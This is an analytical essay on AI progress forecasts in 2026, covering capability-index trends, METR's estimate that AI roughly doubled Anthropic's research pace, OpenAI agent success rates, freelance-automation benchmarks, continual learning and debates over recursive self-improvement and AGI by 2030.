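The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. In September Epoch AI reported a similar rate, about 14 points a year since September 2024.

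Scores then rose faster than the trend. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. Going from 161 to 174 would take more than ten months at 15 points a year, but it took about three. New models arrive irregularly, so this jump could partly reflect when they happened to be released. However, METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

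If the score rises from 174 by 14 points a year, it would reach about 218 at the end of 2029 and 232 at the end of 2030. At twice that pace, it would reach 218 in mid-2028. Nobody knows what an AI with a score of 218 could do. The scale ranks models against one another, and no point on it marks the ability of a skilled professional. A high score also doesn't guarantee competent work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

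The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. If this relationship held for the 44 points between 174 and 218, revenue would rise more than 800-fold, from the $100 billion that the leading developers earn today to about $86 trillion a year, most of the world economy. The relationship will almost certainly weaken before then, and the Project expects revenue growth to slow soon.

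The index also depends on compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. If 14 points a year corresponds to Todd's twelvefold growth, each tenfold increase is worth about 13 points. If compute grows by 50% a year after 2029 and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold and the index would gain about 8.5 points a year. Even that may be too high, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

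### Can current methods produce new knowledge?

OpenAI's best internal model solved more than 100 open mathematical problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of which people had failed to solve for decades. AI could not have copied these answers from its training data, because nobody had found them before. The results therefore disprove the sceptics' long-standing claim that language models can only recombine what people have already written. If that claim were true, extrapolating test scores would be misleading, because AI would stop improving once it could answer the questions people had already solved.

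This progress was also much faster than Todd's extrapolation had suggested. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had saturated Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch had released just over a year earlier and designed to stay out of reach. Epoch has since moved on to 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a computer can check, and by September AI had solved six of them.

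Mathematics is unusually well suited to current methods, though. A proof is either valid or invalid, so a model can practise on enormous numbers of problems and learn from its successes. It can also try thousands of approaches to a single problem without running an experiment or waiting for anyone else. Todd expects AI to solve more open problems within one or two years in theoretical physics and computer science, where much of the work is similar. By contrast, a biologist may have to wait months for a result, and a manager may never find out whether another strategy would have worked better.

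The mathematics results also don't test whether AI can decide what is worth working on, since mathematicians had already stated most of the famous problems precisely. METR tried to test this judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is further along on more routine research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

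Models' judgement is improving too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model on the evaluation-design task, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal notes that METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict when AI will match people at them.

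## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research already, but outsiders can't say by how much. After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The effect appears smaller in OpenAI's figures. Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on whether the acceleration continues, because a one-off doubling of the pace would not move a forecast from 2040 to 2030.

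### Why a speed-up could feed on itself

AI researchers think of changes to a model, write code, run experiments and study the results. If AI does some of this work faster, the next model arrives sooner, and that model may be even better at research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months.

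Suppose AGI is 14 years away at the historical pace of progress, which would put it at the end of 2040. If progress became twice as fast and stayed at that pace, AGI would arrive at the end of 2033. If the pace instead kept doubling every year after that first doubling, AGI would arrive in mid-2029.

AI progress keeps accelerating only if better models speed up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose making a model twice as good takes 12 months. The better model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. That doubling therefore takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.2/1.5), and if the pattern repeats, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. If the better model instead made research only 1.2 times as fast and the next doubling needed 1.5 times as much research, each doubling would take 25% longer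 than the last, and progress would slow down.

Work that AI can't speed up also sets a limit. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

An AI that does 60% of the work ten times as fast makes the whole job only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI made the same point in September 2026, noting that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and that computing power may become a tighter limit. Writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week, and people still have to check the results.

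### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. The blogger Zvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

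METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate draws on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and that METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models. If the acceleration is real, people who look only at released models will therefore see it late.

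METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone brings it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

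Most of this speed-up comes from people using AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

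Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the cuts. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors by providing "a roadmap for others to go faster".

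Anthropic had reasons to welcome the finding, since it was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. But a few months earlier, in its August risk report, the company had been more modest, saying it did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the August report with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access and free use of their models.

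The more serious doubts concern what the index measures and what caused it to rise. METR lists several reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI may matter more than METR thought. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

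An unusually slow start would matter because a company catching up with its competitors can improve quickly even if the field's pace hasn't changed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since Anthropic could have spent more on experiments or on running AI agents. Some of that spending would itself be a use of AI for research. New training methods can also speed up progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason step by step.

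OpenAI's data suggest a smaller acceleration. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the pace has risen by about 17%, compared with 90% at Anthropic. The two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable, but if AI had already doubled the speed of research everywhere, we would expect a larger rise at OpenAI too.

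### Why productivity figures vary so much

Employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both figures could still be right. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go about twice as fast.

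However, people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers thought the tools had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with them, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the experiment is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is still good evidence against relying on employees' impressions.

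METR (2026) struggled to repeat the experiment because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Those whom AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times were probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times in spring 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

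Anthropic's staff were much more optimistic that spring. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

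Counting code can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the increase still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

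In a simple economic model, the speedup depends on how much of research is coding. If coding accounts for a share *c* of research and people do everything else at the old rate, eight times the code produces 8^*c* times the research. That is 1.5 times if coding is a fifth of the work, 2 times if it is a third and 2.8 times if it is half. If much of the extra code is wordy or disposable, all three figures are too high.

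In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Someone willing to make that trade thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. These answers are still opinions, but a question about losing colleagues probably encourages more careful answers than a quick poll. When OpenAI asked about computing power instead, the median researcher would give up 30% of it.

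### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measures how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time, twice the rate in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI found large differences between kinds of work.

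| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The trend may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over, not just better models. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well, but understate it if they chose more ambitious ones. OpenAI's September report found that researchers increasingly delegated high-level and longer tasks, which makes an understatement somewhat more likely.

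An agent that fails half the time can still save time, but how much depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of doing it, with the researcher stepping in when it fails. If describing the task and checking the result take 15 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 1.9 hours per task (0.25 + 0.54 × 3), a speed-up of 1.6 times. If checking takes a full hour, the speed-up falls to about 1.15 times. Researchers at OpenAI found that agents' apparently finished work often contained mistakes and needed close supervision, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

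OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" also sounds stronger than the data. In announcing in September that it had reached this goal, OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents, working alone, still failed at about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Human direction makes up part of this shortfall. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of that length. But the definition sets no success rate, so OpenAI could meet it with a system that usually fails at such tasks.

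People still come up with most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). Another had no confidence that people would remain better than AI at choosing ideas for long.

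### From coding speed-ups to a forecast

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which uses a simple model to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes this difference doubles at a constant rate.

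Let *u* be today's uplift, *U* the uplift of an Automated Coder, and *D* the doubling time in months. The wait is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from mid-August 2026.

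| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 20 | June 2027 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 32 | November 2030 |

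Changing the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the Project's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The other two inputs matter more, and both depend on the kind of evidence that has proved unreliable. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift. Even that value gives an Automated Coder in 2030, if the doubling time is right.

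The Project first estimated the doubling time from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part added by AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

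The Project argues that surveys overstating AI's contribution do little harm here unless the bias is growing. This is true if employees always overstate it by the same factor, since the factor cancels out. But METR's 2025 programmers reported a gain when AI had slowed them down, so they weren't just exaggerating a real gain. If Anthropic's early figure of 1.25 contained a similar error, we can't tell what multiple of the true gain the later figure represents.

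An Automated Coder would also leave much of research unautomated. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making coding alone 20 times as fast makes research only 1.9 times as fast. To speed up research further, AI would have to get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the Project calls research taste.

### The forecasts move to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is essentially what the Project means by AGI, will arrive before 2028. As before, they assume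 in both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development.

In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The Project took it to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't increase.

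The Project then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The Project's full model, keeping only the simulations that match an AI speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
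| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if AI can keep accelerating through better software alone |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress was partly catch-up, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason. The February result also moves later if the model has to match a lower speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

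In the Project's own model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November was less than 4%. To raise a 4% probability to 50%, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't (0.96/0.04 = 24). Evidence ten times as likely would raise it to only 29%. Throwing out every simulation inconsistent with METR's estimate therefore treats one uncertain estimate as established. A forecaster could still reasonably decide that the model had been badly wrong, and the Project is looking into why.

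The update shows other signs of haste. The Project said it wanted to publish quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the overall conclusions. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would have sped up progress by about 1.24 times, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

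### Naam's case from real work

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that forecasts like these rely on tests that make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI completes real tasks of different lengths inside their companies. From these data, Naam estimates that AI's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

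Extrapolations from test scores give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. Naam's figure for OpenAI is already generous, since it allows for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the test-based trend between June and October.

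OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for its two groups of tasks, and fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations to much shorter tasks, so these numbers are very approximate. Naam seems to be right about reliability, which has barely improved. But agents have become much better at longer tasks that they complete only some of the time, and that improvement is not far behind the test-based trend.

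Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of a working year (2,000 hours) takes 12.9 doublings. That would happen by early 2032 if the horizon doubles every five months, but not until about 2047 if it doubles every 19 months.

Differences in expertise may explain some of the gap's size. An expert who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed, and OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the expert's time. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of 3 or 4 times, and it would not explain why the gap is growing.

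Faulty requests could explain part of the slow growth. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). Better models would then raise the 50% horizon quickly and the 80% horizon slowly. Naam adjusts for this problem, but the right adjustment is uncertain. It would help to know how often human employees succeed at the same requests under the same scoring, since they would probably fall short of 100% too.

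AI can also speed up research without being reliable, as long as people can easily check its work. A low 80% horizon is therefore a weaker objection to METR's estimate of today's speed-up than to a forecast that AI will do research alone. Companies can't replace their researchers with agents that fail at one in five short tasks unless other agents catch the mistakes.

Naam's figures also come from OpenAI and Google, while the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so both sides could be right about the companies they studied. Naam calls Anthropic irresponsible for withholding comparable data. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks. Monthly success rates on real tasks, grouped by task length as OpenAI's are, would show whether Anthropic's agents have become more reliable or have mainly improved at work that is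 easy to check.

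## What could delay AGI beyond 2030?

AGI could arrive after 2030 if AI remains poor at work that computers can't score, if it doesn't learn on the job, or if investors or governments slow development down. The evidence for the first two obstacles weakened in 2026. In November the best AI agent completed 41% of a set of freelance projects as well as a professional, up from 2.5% in October 2025. But a financial crisis or a deliberate slowdown could delay AGI even if current methods are good enough to reach it.

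### Objections that 2026 has overtaken

A sceptical essay from April 2025 predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. Its argument was reasonable at the time, but several of its premises no longer hold.

| Premise in April 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI fails ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles that people find easy | Overtaken: the best scores are above 90% |
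| Progress is slow and incremental | Overtaken |
| Most experts and superforecasters think AGI is closer to 50 or 100 years away than 5 or 10 | Overtaken: recent medians are around 2050 |
| AI can't replace people even in the jobs that suit it best | Weakened: AI now completes many whole projects, but few whole jobs |
| The stock market doesn't expect AGI within five years | Unclear: investors are paying for a huge expansion, but it could be profitable without AGI |
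| AI has had little visible effect on productivity | Still holds for the economy as a whole |
| AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that are not in sight | Disputed |
| Robotics has made dismal progress | Matters less, because AGI covers only cognitive work |
| Some leaders have been wrong before | Still true |

The puzzles were the essay's first example. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The productivity premise has held up better. US output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its growth range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

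One explanation for the weak productivity figures is that companies take years to adopt new technology. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejected this, arguing that AI lacked the abilities companies needed to use it more widely. Testing AI on paid work can help show which explanation is right.

### Work that computers can't score

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a freelance project without help. Its 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

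An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues chose overall judgements because work could meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional.

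In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned only 1.2% of the projects' total value, so it succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, a result Anthropic released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

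Better test conditions explain part of the rise. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their drafts. An employer could do the same, so agents have become more useful, but the scores may overstate how much the models themselves have improved.

A rate can't exceed 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose 27-fold in just over a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold rise would take the automation rate to 95% by about the end of 2027. That assumes the remaining projects are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which they may not be.

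The failures of 2025 were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By July 2026, some failures were harder to spot. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked convincing until evaluators noticed its crude prongs. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

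AI also has trouble recognising such failures. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. So at least 65% of the projects the AI judge accepted were not good enough (1 − 6.25/17.9). This matters for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning depends on answers that a computer can check.

The index's results are also a reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. If its success rate follows the same curve as in the earlier Mythos example, it should complete an 11.5-hour task about 74% of the time, but it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects. This gap fits Naam's argument that real work is messier than benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety also found that the models' success rates didn't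 fall as projects got longer, so length is a poor guide to difficulty outside fields such as coding.

Even a perfect score wouldn't establish AGI, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine marketing. This work may be harder for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes all of it.

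### Learning on the job

New employees usually improve over months as they learn how a company works. Language models lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning, because developers normally fix a model's internal settings before release. A model can use notes and earlier messages, but it has to compress or discard them when they become too long. Models also need far more examples than people do. Their training text contains trillions of words, thousands of times as many as a person hears or reads in a lifetime.

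Patel was one of the best-known proponents of this objection. In December 2025 he expected AGI in "the next decade or two". In an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that companies were training models in one skill after another, which would make little sense if they were close to an AI that learned as people do.

Amodei replied that AI may not need to learn like a person. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei told Patel that a model's use of the text it is given falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning itself would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Patel still described continual learning as something models lacked.

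AI has improved enormously at learning within a single session, but it still does very poorly in some unfamiliar games that people can solve. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives an agent games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed correctly what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

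| Model | Date | Score, keeping only its own notes | Score, with its developer's memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | No score given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | No score given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher with a memory system that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so much of its remaining difficulty came from keeping track of what it had learned. It has since scored 100% with such a system, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

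The foundation also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With its memory system, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in this comparison. The result shows that AI does not always need more experience than a person to learn something new.

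The games have fixed rules and clear goals, though, and ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI. The test also doesn't measure whether an AI can build up expertise over months and apply it to a new problem. An office assistant who mastered each task within an hour but remembered only a page of notes the next morning would still be frustrating to work with.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel still thinks models lack this ability, but he now expects AI to do the research needed to develop it. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

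The main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits current models for the same reasons mathematics does. Mathematicians also want theories that help them understand a subject, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that produces a better model, even if nobody can explain why it works.

He also cites signs that AI is taking over research. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show heavier use, but they don't measure how much of the resulting work was valuable.

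Cindy Wu objected that the hardest part of AI research is finding a measure of progress that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters a new video game. He added that improvements often spread beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

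Patel funded an experiment on another part of Wu's objection, the need for better data. A Princeton student working with him compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from AI-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without subject expertise, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

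This answer works well for general ability but less well for learning on the job. To find out whether an AI improves over three months of work, researchers may have to wait three months or build a realistic simulation of the job. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts the argument for another reason. He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years, but doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

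Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't do his video editor's job. His forecast depends on automated researchers making as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. If they only doubled that pace, the same progress would take about three years.

### Bottlenecks in research and review

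Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that AI can keep accelerating its own development. In November 2026, he debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI recursively improves itself on a fixed supply of chips and data and might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

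Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A 20% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040 would imply about 26% by the end of 2030, if the yearly risk were constant in between. This is a rough guide, because the two dates refer to different milestones and full automation may include physical work. But it suggests that even a leading sceptic of rapid self-improvement might take AGI by 2030 seriously. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any Steam game and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

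Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as its need for so many examples to disappear soon afterwards. Erdil answers that there is still too little evidence for such a powerful feedback loop.

Economic data give Erdil some support. Garicano and Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That becomes a serious obstacle if spending stops growing.

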